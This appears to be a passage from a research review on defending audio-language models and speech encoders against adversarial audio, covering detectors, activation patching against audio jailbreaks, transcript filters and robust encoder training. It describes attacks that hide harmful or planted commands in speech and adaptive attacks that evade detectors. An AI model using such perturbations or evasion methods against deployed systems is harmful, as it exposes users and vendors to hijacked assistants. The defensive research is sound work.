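The diffusion-based defence barely weakened the feature-vocoder attack by Liao and colleagues, perhaps because a vocoder has already rebuilt the speech, leaving little unnatural sound for the diffusion model to remove. In the same experiments, the defence raised Whisper small's word error rate on clean speech by 1.4 points.

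### Detecting manipulated audio

A detector flags suspicious recordings without changing them, so its drawbacks on clean speech are false alarms and computing time. *WaveGuard* (2021) transcribes each recording before and after a transformation such as resampling, and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. Against attackers who hadn't adapted to it, it classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly for targeted attacks, and 83% to 92% for an untargeted universal attack. The precise sentence that a targeted attack forces from a recogniser tends to disappear when the sound changes slightly, but a transcript garbled by an untargeted attack may stay garbled.

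The recogniser has to run twice. The transformations took at most 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.5 seconds or more for each transcription.

Adaptive attackers defeated the quantisation and filtering versions of *WaveGuard* with quiet perturbations. They couldn't easily defeat the version that rebuilds the sound from a Mel spectrogram unless they added clearly audible noise. T-SemAttack is audible anyway, and rebuilding the sound that way only reduced VibeVoice's error rate from 103.9% to 59.0%. But Zhang and colleagues used the method only to clean recordings, not to detect attacks. Many transcripts must have changed for the error rate to fall that far, which might have been enough to trigger an alarm.

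Chen and colleagues tested detectors on their own attacks against audio-language models. Because these models give open-ended answers, they compared the model's output probabilities, rather than transcripts, before and after each transformation of the audio. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all four transformations they took from *WaveGuard* scored below 0.6. Hiding part of the audio from the model scored 0.71 to 0.85.

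Measuring attention worked better. The attacks made the language model attend more to the audio and less to the user's instruction, and a simple classifier trained on this difference caught 93% of them, with 98% of its alarms correct. Chen and colleagues then tried to evade the classifier by changing the attack to shift attention less. The classifier caught only 69% of the changed attacks, with 90% of its alarms correct, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

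Even the better figures could mean many false alarms in a real service. Assuming half of the test recordings were attacks, the detector flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. In a service where one recording in 1,000 is an attack, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each attack detected.

A deployer could also check the encoder's embedding directly. One standard method is to compute the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of embeddings from clean speech and flag an embedding h if

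$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

is unusually large. This might catch some of the perturbations that push the embedding away from clean speech, though an embedding can move far from that of its own recording and still resemble ordinary speech. It should do worse against imitation, since the attacker is aiming for the embedding of a normal spoken command. The closer the imitation, the less there is to detect. An attacker who knows the check can also add d to the loss. Neither *WaveGuard* nor Chen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, and the attempt by Fortier and colleagues to find backdoors by clustering embeddings mostly separated men from women.

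### Patching activations

*SPIRIT* defends against jailbreaks, attacks that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Djanibekov and colleagues optimised perturbations through all of Qwen2-Audio, with an amplitude cap of 0.05, until it began to comply with harmful spoken requests. They then looked for the neurons that the perturbation disturbed most, using the average change in each neuron's activation A_i over a sequence of length L:

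$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big|$$

Activation patching replaces the activations of the most sensitive neurons with the values they have on clean audio. It can act on either the encoder or the language model, and it changes no weights. In the table, "blocked" is the share of attacks that failed to produce a compliant answer. The chat score, from 1 to 10, measures the quality of answers to harmless questions. The last two columns give word error rates on LibriSpeech.

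| Treatment | Blocked | Chat score | Easier speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| Denoiser | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| Faint white noise | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% | 6.27% |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% | 5.89% |
| Patching 20% of language-model neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% | 6.69% |
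| Adding 1 to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 100.0% | 5.97 | 85.93% | 90.68% |

Patching the language model kept the chat score at about its undefended level. The score rose by 0.03 to 0.06, which may be chance, since the test used only a tenth of the benchmark. Transcription got worse, by 0.5 to 1.0 points on the easier recordings and 0.6 to 1.4 on the harder ones, although Djanibekov and colleagues conclude that this version fully preserves usefulness. It also takes three times as much inference.

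The 99.1% security score and the 6.83 usefulness score come from different systems. To measure security, the researchers patched in activations from the clean recording, which a deployer under attack wouldn't have. To measure usefulness, they approximated those activations with a denoiser. It is therefore unknown how many attacks a deployable version would block. The attacker also hadn't adapted to the patching. The security score counts an attack as blocked if the answer lacks certain phrases, so the model in the last row scores 100% even though it can barely transcribe clean speech.

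This attack was also easy to stop. White noise capped at less than half the attack's amplitude limit blocked 97.6% of attempts, and the denoiser alone matched patching on security. T-SemAttack still worked against two denoisers, and nobody has reported how patching affects it.

A deployer might also put a different language model behind the same encoder. Chen and colleagues made attacks on a local copy of Voxtral Mini, using gradients through the whole model. They sent the attacks that succeeded locally to Mistral's hosted Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small, which share an audio encoder but have different language models. Across six kinds of misbehaviour, the attacks succeeded in an average of 72% of trials on Mini and 45% on Small. Changing the language model lowered the success rate but left a serious vulnerability, at least between two models from one developer.

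### Safety filters that read the transcript

Many text-based products check what the user wrote before the model answers. An audio product can check a transcript of the recording in the same way, but this can miss an attack because the audio-language model answers from the embedding, and a transcript records very little of what changed there. A recogniser outputs the most likely word at each step. If a perturbation lowers the probability of "weather" from 0.95 to 0.60, the transcript still reads "weather", although the embedding has moved and a language model may respond to it differently.

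In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2025) made audio-language models produce harmful answers by hiding perturbations in harmless recordings, such as questions about the weather. Listeners could still understand the recordings, and a filter that checks an accurate transcript of the question would not flag it.

Transcription errors can also help the attacker. Djanibekov and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on their perturbed requests and found that it tended to lose sensitive words. In three of six published examples about explosives, it transcribed "bomb" as another word, and one request seemed to be about building a van. A filter that checks the transcript would pass those three but could still catch the others.

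Imitation attacks are easier to catch if the filter checks the audio-language model's own transcript. When Ziv and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe their recordings, it usually printed the attacker's command, so a filter could check that command. A separate recogniser with an unrelated encoder might print what the speaker really said, and the mismatch between the two transcripts would be a warning. However, "unlock the door" is not harmful text, so the filter would also need information about who is allowed to give the command.

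Checking the model's answer catches harmful text from any source, including the answers that Dingeto and colleagues obtained, but it misses answers that look innocent. When Chen and colleagues had models compare their own answers with the user's instruction, the check caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless recordings. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim it couldn't hear the audio. For models that use tools, the deployer can check the action instead. Voxtral Mini often asked for confirmation before sending an email. It produced the attacker's text in 89% of trials but completed the action in only 59%.

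## Training speech encoders to resist perturbation

A developer can retrain the encoder so that a perturbed recording produces nearly the same embedding as a clean one. This would protect every component that uses the encoder's output, whereas filters and detectors deal with a perturbation before or after it reaches the encoder. The usual method is adversarial training. At each step, the developer uses projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that works against the current weights, then adjusts the weights so that it does less harm.

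Speech researchers have tried for years to train recognisers to resist perturbation. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) reports attacks that raised a recogniser's word error rate to as much as 90%, compared with 55% after adversarial training. The training also lowered the error rate on ordinary recordings from 18.3% to 16.5%. But the attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, so an attack that took many steps would probably have raised the error rate further. This kind of training also needs transcripts and protects only one task, whereas an encoder that many developers share has to resist attacks on tasks that haven't been chosen when it is trained.

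### The precedent from images

*Robust CLIP* solved a version of this problem in 2024 for the image encoder CLIP. Its method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs no labels and no knowledge of the task. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

where φ is the encoder in training, φ_org is a frozen copy of the original, and z is any image within ε of the clean image x. The loss compares the worst perturbed embedding with the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. Since z may equal x, a low loss also keeps the clean embedding where it was.

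Suppose the worst distance for some image is 3 units. The new encoder's clean embedding is then at most 3 units from the original one, and no permitted perturbation can move it by more than 6. If an attacker tries to imitate an image whose original embedding is 10 units away, the perturbed embedding will still be at least 7 units from that target. These bounds are guaranteed only if 3 units is the true maximum, and projected gradient descent gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

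An earlier method called TeCoA trained CLIP on labelled images using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. Vision-language models use that length, so an encoder trained this way can disrupt the network that connects it to the language model. FARE uses squared distance, which constrains both length and direction.

The researchers trained FARE for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. The table shows scores averaged over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The first column lists the values of ε used in training.

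| Model and encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| LLaVA, TeCoA (4/255) | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE (2/255) | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA, FARE (4/255) | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, original CLIP | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE (2/255) | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| OpenFlamingo, FARE (4/255) | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

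The improvement is large, but LLaVA with the more robust FARE encoder still lost about 60% of its clean score under the stronger attack. Targeted attacks were easier to prevent. With the encoders trained at 4/255, no attack made LLaVA print the attacker's chosen text. If a robust Whisper encoder behaved similarly, it might stop an attacker from planting a command but not from garbling the speech.

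On clean images, the 4/255 version lowered LLaVA's COCO captioning score by 11%, from 115.5 to 102.4, and its score on questions about text inside images by 26%, from 37.1 to 27.6. The training seems to degrade fine detail most.

*Robust CLIP* suggests that the method would work for any model with an embedding layer between two kinds of input. Whisper's encoder provides that layer in an audio-language model, so the same loss can be applied to recordings instead of images. The speech studies below use parts of this approach, but none puts a robust Whisper encoder into an existing audio-language model.

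### Stabilising every layer of a speech encoder

The closest counterpart in speech is *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026), which uses the encoders wav2vec 2.0 Large, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large. Developers often freeze such an encoder and train only a small classifier on a weighted mixture of its layers. The best mixture varies by task, so training for stability in the last layer alone may leave a future task relying on unstable layers.

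The method first measures how much a perturbation changes each layer:

$$d_\ell=\frac{1}{T D\,\sigma_\ell^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h^\ell_t(x+\delta)-h^\ell_t(x)\rVert_2^2$$

Here h is the output of layer ℓ at frame t, T is the number of frames, and D is the width of each vector. Dividing by σ², the layer's typical squared activation, puts all layers on the same scale. A value of 0.04 means the change is about a fifth as large as the layer's normal output.

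The method then combines the layers with a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\beta(d)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big]$$

L is the number of layers, and Mousavi and colleagues set β to 30. For three layers with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the average is 0.4 but the smooth maximum is 0.86, so training concentrates on the least stable layer.

An encoder could make all these values tiny by producing the same output for every recording, which would be perfectly stable and useless. The training objective therefore includes a second term that ties the new encoder to the original on clean speech:

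$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{LSE}_\beta(d)+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pres}}(x)\Big]$$

The term 𝓛_pres is the distance between the new and original encoders' outputs for the clean recording, averaged over all layers and measured on the same scale as d. This objective separates resisting attacks from preserving clean embeddings, whereas FARE uses one distance for both.

The clean-speech term was essential. Without it, perturbations moved wav2vec 2.0's representations 93.2% less than in the untreated encoder, a bigger reduction than with the full objective. But clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points, and the gain in accuracy under attack shrank from 43.8 points to 13.5.

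### When movement changes the answer

The classifier divides the space of representations into regions, one for each answer. Its margin m(x) is the distance from a recording's clean representation to the nearest boundary. If an attack moves the representation by a vector r, the answer can't change as long as

$$\lVert r\rVert_2<m(x)$$

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the boundary is the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 0 and the clean representation is the point (2, 1). The margin is then (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2. A perturbation that moves the point 1.5 units straight towards the boundary leaves it on the correct side, half a unit away. Moving it 2.5 units towards the boundary would change the answer, but moving it 2.5 units parallel to the boundary would not. Keeping the movement smaller than the margin is therefore sufficient to preserve the answer, but not necessary.

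The mixture of layers determines r. Suppose an attack can move an early layer by 3 units and the last layer by 0.5. A task that uses only the last layer is safe at a margin of 2. A task that gives the early layer 80% of the weight and the last layer 20% might fail at the same margin, because its input could move by up to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 units. Limiting how far the least stable layer can move protects both tasks, because a weighted average of the layers can't move further than the layer that moves most.

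After training the encoder, Mousavi and colleagues freeze it, fit a classifier on clean recordings, and then adjust the classifier to enlarge its margins. This adjustment uses no perturbed recordings.

### Results on four tasks

The researchers tested keyword spotting, intent recognition, speaker identification and emotion recognition. A recording counted towards robust accuracy only if the answer stayed correct under all four attacks, each limited to a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels. The attacker could compute gradients through the robust encoder, the layer mixture and the classifier. The table shows robust accuracy on wav2vec 2.0, with the average change in clean accuracy in the last column.

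| Training | Keywords | Intent | Speaker | Emotion | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | – |
| FARE-style | 39.7% | 36.8% | 16.0% | 9.7% | −3.4 points |
| Last layer stabilised | 38.2% | 36.1% | 15.6% | 9.8% | −3.0 points |
| All layers stabilised | 62.2% | 61.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% | −2.1 points |
| All layers, then larger margins | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% | −3.2 points |
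| Separate adversarial training for each task | 82.9% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 38.7% | −4.5 points |

Across all 12 pairs of encoder and task, stabilising every layer raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. The FARE-style version raised robust accuracy by about 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 3.2. Enlarging the margins raised robust accuracy by another 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1.

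Most of the advantage over FARE came from including all the layers rather than from emphasising the worst one. On wav2vec 2.0, minimising a plain average over layers gained 39.3 points, compared with 43.8 for the smooth maximum.

Training the encoder took 18.9 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, using 100 hours of unlabelled speech. Each new task then needed 0.37 hours of margin refinement. Full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task, so the shared encoder takes less total training time for two or more tasks. Its robust accuracy is lower because it is trained without knowing the tasks in advance.

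The attack that only maximised movement in the embeddings was usually much weaker than the attacks that also used the classifier. With the fully trained system, 84.6% of intent answers survived the embedding attack, compared with 68.3% for an attack on the classifier's margin. Testing a robust encoder only with attacks on its embeddings could therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Why the numbers may not carry over to Whisper

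None of the three encoders is Whisper, and none of the systems includes a language model. In every task, the system chooses from a fixed list of answers.

The classifiers also average all the frames of a recording before classifying it, which hides local damage. If a recording has 250 frames and an attack moves ten of them by 5 units in the same direction, the average moves by only 0.2 units. That would rarely change the classifier's speaker prediction. But ten frames of Whisper's output cover a fifth of a second, which is long enough for the word "not". A language model that receives the frames in sequence could then misinterpret the whole instruction.

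The attacks were also faint. Their limit was 30 decibels, and T-SemAttack's perturbations had nearly five times the amplitude that this allows. Mousavi and colleagues varied the limit from 24 to 36 decibels and the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but even at 24 decibels a perturbation can have only 6.3% of the speech's amplitude.

Most audio-language models use only the encoder's last layer, and there stabilising every layer may have no advantage over FARE, which stabilises only the last. Mousavi and colleagues measured how far an attack moved each layer on the intent task. At the last layer, the FARE encoder moved less than the others, but it moved more than they did at most earlier layers, which the classifiers in the experiment could also use. The researchers didn't report accuracy for a classifier restricted to the last layer. On the available measurements, a developer protecting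 a model like Qwen2-Audio would have no clear reason to prefer stabilising every layer.

Models that use several encoder layers are a better match. SALMONN-2's adapter combines the outputs of all its encoder's layers. In *Listen like a Teacher*, Tripathi and Menon (2026) modified Whisper itself to combine blocks of encoder layers, then trained it on noisy audio to match a teacher that processed clean audio. Their method lowered word error rates and reduced invented text in noisy recordings. They designed it for ordinary noise, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would resist optimised perturbations.

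### Adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper

In a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Wu and Liu trained Whisper directly, but as a complete speech recogniser. Mousavi and colleagues cite the paper as an example of adversarial fine-tuning for a single task. Wang and colleagues looked for the layers most vulnerable to attack and added penalties to keep attention patterns and features stable there. They tested mainly on LibriSpeech, so the method's effect on other languages and on sounds other than speech remains unclear.

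*TransferBreaker* covers more ground, with Whisper medium and large-v3-turbo among its four recognisers and Polish, Portuguese and Arabic as its main test languages. It addresses the case of a vendor who fine-tunes a public model in private and fears attacks made on the public version. Its training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big)+4\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\lVert h(x+\delta)-h_{\mathrm{base}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

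The first two terms penalise transcription errors on clean and perturbed speech, where y is the correct transcript. The third, like FARE, pulls the perturbed representation h towards the frozen public model's representation of the clean recording (d is the number of values compared). FARE uses the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest, whereas here δ is chosen to cause transcription errors. Half of the training perturbations come from the public model's gradients. The other half start from those gradients and shift gradually towards the gradients of the model being trained.

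The table gives word error rates for Whisper medium in Polish, with perturbations limited to 27 decibels. The last column is for an attacker who knows the defence and trains a surrogate with the same procedure on different data.

| Training | Clean speech | Attack made on public Whisper | Attack made on a surrogate with the same defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
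| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | – |
| Perturbations from public Whisper only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| Full method | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

Ordinary private fine-tuning gave little protection. Across all models and languages, attacks made on the public version raised the average word error rate of fine-tuned recognisers from 16.4% to 92.6%. With the full method, the average was 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech. The increase in error on clean speech varied, and was only 0.1 points for large-v3-turbo in Portuguese.

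Training only on perturbations from the public model worked best against attacks from that model, but attacks from a surrogate with the same defence raised the error rate to 57.6%. The full method reduced this to 44.1%, still nearly four times the clean rate. In Portuguese, the error rate was also higher under attacks from the surrogate (44.7%) than under attacks from public Whisper (21.7%). The surrogate only approximated the private model, but if a developer published a robust encoder, attackers would have its exact weights.

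The term that resembles FARE helped on Whisper medium. Leaving it out raised the Polish word error rate under attack from 24.2% to 28.4% and the clean rate from 12.0% to 12.8%. This is encouraging for a FARE-style Whisper encoder, but the results are for complete recognisers, and some of the resistance may lie in the decoder, which audio-language models discard.

Resistance to one kind of perturbation may not extend to another. Liao and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of Whisper small, which resisted ordinary projected gradient descent but not speech rebuilt from altered features.

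### Robust speech tokenisers

Zhang and colleagues, who built T-SemAttack, also trained a tokeniser, ROSETok, to withstand it. ROSETok has an encoder, a quantiser with nine layers and a decoder that rebuilds the sound. The encoder receives a noisy recording and learns to match the embedding that a frozen Whisper large-v3 encoder produces from the clean version. The loss for this part is one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

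Training had two phases. The first used 96,700 hours of English and Chinese speech with Gaussian noise and took about 20 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. The second, which Zhang and colleagues call attack-aware fine-tuning, used 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings perturbed by T-SemAttack.

To measure how much meaning survived, they fed the embeddings of several tokenisers to SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and trained it on clean speech to recognise the intent of spoken commands. One of the other tokenisers was StableToken, which is trained to keep its tokens constant under ordinary noise. Higher scores are better.

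| Tokeniser | Clean | Gaussian noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before quantisation | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after quantisation | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
| ROSETok, noise training only | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, attack-aware fine-tuning | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken resisted Gaussian noise best but collapsed under T-SemAttack. Its score under attack was lower after quantisation than before.

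Comparing ROSETok's score of 77.9 with StableToken's 35.0 favours ROSETok, because its fine-tuned version had trained on examples of the same attack and StableToken had not. The ROSETok version trained only with Gaussian noise is the fairer comparison. It scored 62.4, so 27.4 points of the 42.9-point gap preceded the attack-aware phase. That phase also lowered ROSETok's score under Gaussian noise by 3.6 points, which suggests that the tokeniser became somewhat specialised.

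T-SemAttack was also not optimised against ROSETok. Zhang and colleagues report no attack that adds ROSETok's encoder to the surrogates, though an attacker with ROSETok's weights could easily do this. The score of 77.9 therefore measures resistance to transferred attacks, and a direct attack might lower it a lot. Zhang and colleagues warn that ROSETok is not a complete defence and that its robustness depends on the training data and the attacker's abilities.

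Whisper was a much better teacher than HuBERT. When a small classifier replaced the language model, the version trained with Whisper had an intent score of 73.9 and the version trained with HuBERT had 31.5, although both reconstructed the audio about equally well.

### Replacing the encoder in an existing model

A vendor can swap in a robust encoder without other changes only if its clean embeddings are close to those that the adapter learned to read. FARE achieves this by staying near the original CLIP, which LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use unchanged. Many audio-language models contain a fine-tuned Whisper encoder instead. Let E be public Whisper, E′ the vendor's version, r(x) the drift between them, and R a robust encoder trained to stay close to E. Replacing E′ with R changes the adapter's input on clean speech by

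$$R(x)-E'(x)=\big[R(x)-E(x)\big]-r(x)$$

Even if R matched public Whisper perfectly on clean speech, it would still differ from a fine-tuned encoder by the full drift between that encoder and public Whisper. The vendor of a fine-tuned model would need to train a robust version of its own encoder, using that encoder's clean embeddings as the reference. A robust copy of large-v3 would fit only models that kept large-v3 frozen, and the Whisper encoders in SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 would each need a separate robust version.

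ROSETok is not a direct replacement either. Its embedding vectors have 1,280 dimensions, like those of Whisper large-v3, but its loss matches only the vectors' direction. An adapter trained on Whisper may also depend on their length, the problem that *Robust CLIP* identified in TeCoA. Rescaling ROSETok's vectors might be enough, since the normalisation at the end of Whisper's encoder tends to even out the lengths of its vectors. However, Zhang and colleagues trained a new language model on ROSETok's embeddings and didn't try ROSETok in an existing one.

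If the embeddings don't match, the vendor has to retrain the adapter. This can take little compute if the encoder and language model stay frozen, as in SALMONN. Retraining the adapter may not be enough for a model like Qwen2.5-Omni, whose encoder, adapter and language model were trained together on a huge amount of audio.

The replacement encoder should also keep abilities that the robust training did not cover. A penalty on changes to clean embeddings protects only the kinds of sound in the training data. ROSETok's training speech was in English and Chinese, while Whisper handles many more languages. A vendor would have to check accents, rare languages, music and background sounds separately.

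A deeper problem is that robust training can teach the encoder to ignore background sounds. Suppose s is a distant siren, faint enough to count as a permitted perturbation of the speech x. Robust training then pushes the embedding of x + s towards that of x, which removes information about the siren. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, few users would mind if the encoder ignored the siren, but at the 16.3 decibels of T-SemAttack, it would be plainly audible. Including recordings of speech with sirens in the clean data would train the encoder to preserve the siren, but this would still conflict with the robust training, so a model that resists louder attacks may have to become worse at detecting quiet sounds.

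The results of Mousavi and colleagues may show a similar trade-off. Stabilising all layers lowered average clean accuracy across the three encoders by 1.3 points for intent recognition and 1.6 for keyword spotting. The drop was larger for the two tasks that depend most on the sound of the voice, at 2.2 points for emotion recognition and 3.1 for speaker identification.

A vendor then has to test the new encoder with attacks that compute gradients through that encoder. Reusing perturbations made for ordinary Whisper would mostly measure how well those attacks transfer. The tests should include attacks that imitate a chosen command and attacks that push the embedding away from clean speech, since robust training may stop one more easily than the other. At least one attack should go through the complete model, because attacks on the embedding alone did less damage to the intent classifier. The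 tests should also include rebuilt speech like that of Liao and colleagues, because it doesn't fit the usual limits on added noise.

### One robust encoder or many different ones

A shared robust encoder would spread the cost of training across its users. Researchers could focus their testing on one set of weights, and if the encoder's embeddings stayed compatible between versions, vendors could install a fix by replacing a file. But attackers would have the weights too, and any perturbation that defeated the encoder would threaten every product built on it. If each vendor used a different private encoder, attackers would have to rely on perturbations transferring from other models.

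A simple model shows how good the shared encoder would have to be. Suppose there are n products with different ordinary encoders. An attacker holds one of those encoders and makes a single perturbation, which succeeds at rate a on the product with that encoder and at an average rate T on the others. If all the products switched to one robust encoder, the attacker would succeed at rate b on each. The switch reduces the average number of successes if

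$$b<\frac{a+(n-1)\,T}{n}$$

With ten products, a = 90% and T = 20%, a shared encoder is an improvement only if direct attacks on it succeed less than 27% of the time. With T = 60%, the threshold rises to 63%. These rates are invented, but with many products the formula depends mainly on b and T, so a shared encoder has to resist attackers who have its weights about as well as separate encoders resist attackers who don't.

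The evidence on T depends on how the encoders differ. Raina and colleagues found that their muting segment did not transfer between sizes of Whisper, and four attacks made on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT barely affected Whisper small. But T-SemAttack disrupted recognisers that were not used to optimise it, and ordinary fine-tuned copies offer hardly any diversity, as the 92.6% error rate in *TransferBreaker* shows. Vendors who fine-tune the same public weights in the ordinary way have most of the risks of sharing an encoder without the benefit of a robust one.

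There is no comparable figure for b in an audio-language model. In the classification experiments on wav2vec 2.0, attackers with access to the complete system used perturbations at 30 decibels to reverse about 39% of the answers that were correct on clean speech, even after training had stabilised all layers and enlarged the margins. Louder perturbations would do more damage.

The model also does not account for attackers adapting over time. An attacker who can download several different encoders can attack them one by one, or optimise against all of them together, as Zhang and colleagues did with their surrogates. Encoder diversity delays such an attacker, and it protects best when vendors keep their weights private.

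Publishing a robust encoder could help attackers target vendors who don't adopt it. In Mei and colleagues' image experiments, perturbations transferred much better from FARE to ordinary CLIP than the other way round. If speech encoders behave the same way, a robust Whisper might be a useful surrogate for attacking private encoders derived from ordinary Whisper. Vendors who use the public Whisper encoder unchanged would face little additional risk, because attackers can already download it.

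Vendors could combine the two approaches by starting from a public robust encoder and continuing the adversarial training privately. Attackers would then know the starting weights and the training method but not the final weights. For Whisper medium in Polish, an attacker in roughly that position raised the word error rate to 44.1%, compared with 24.2% for an attacker who used only the ordinary public model.
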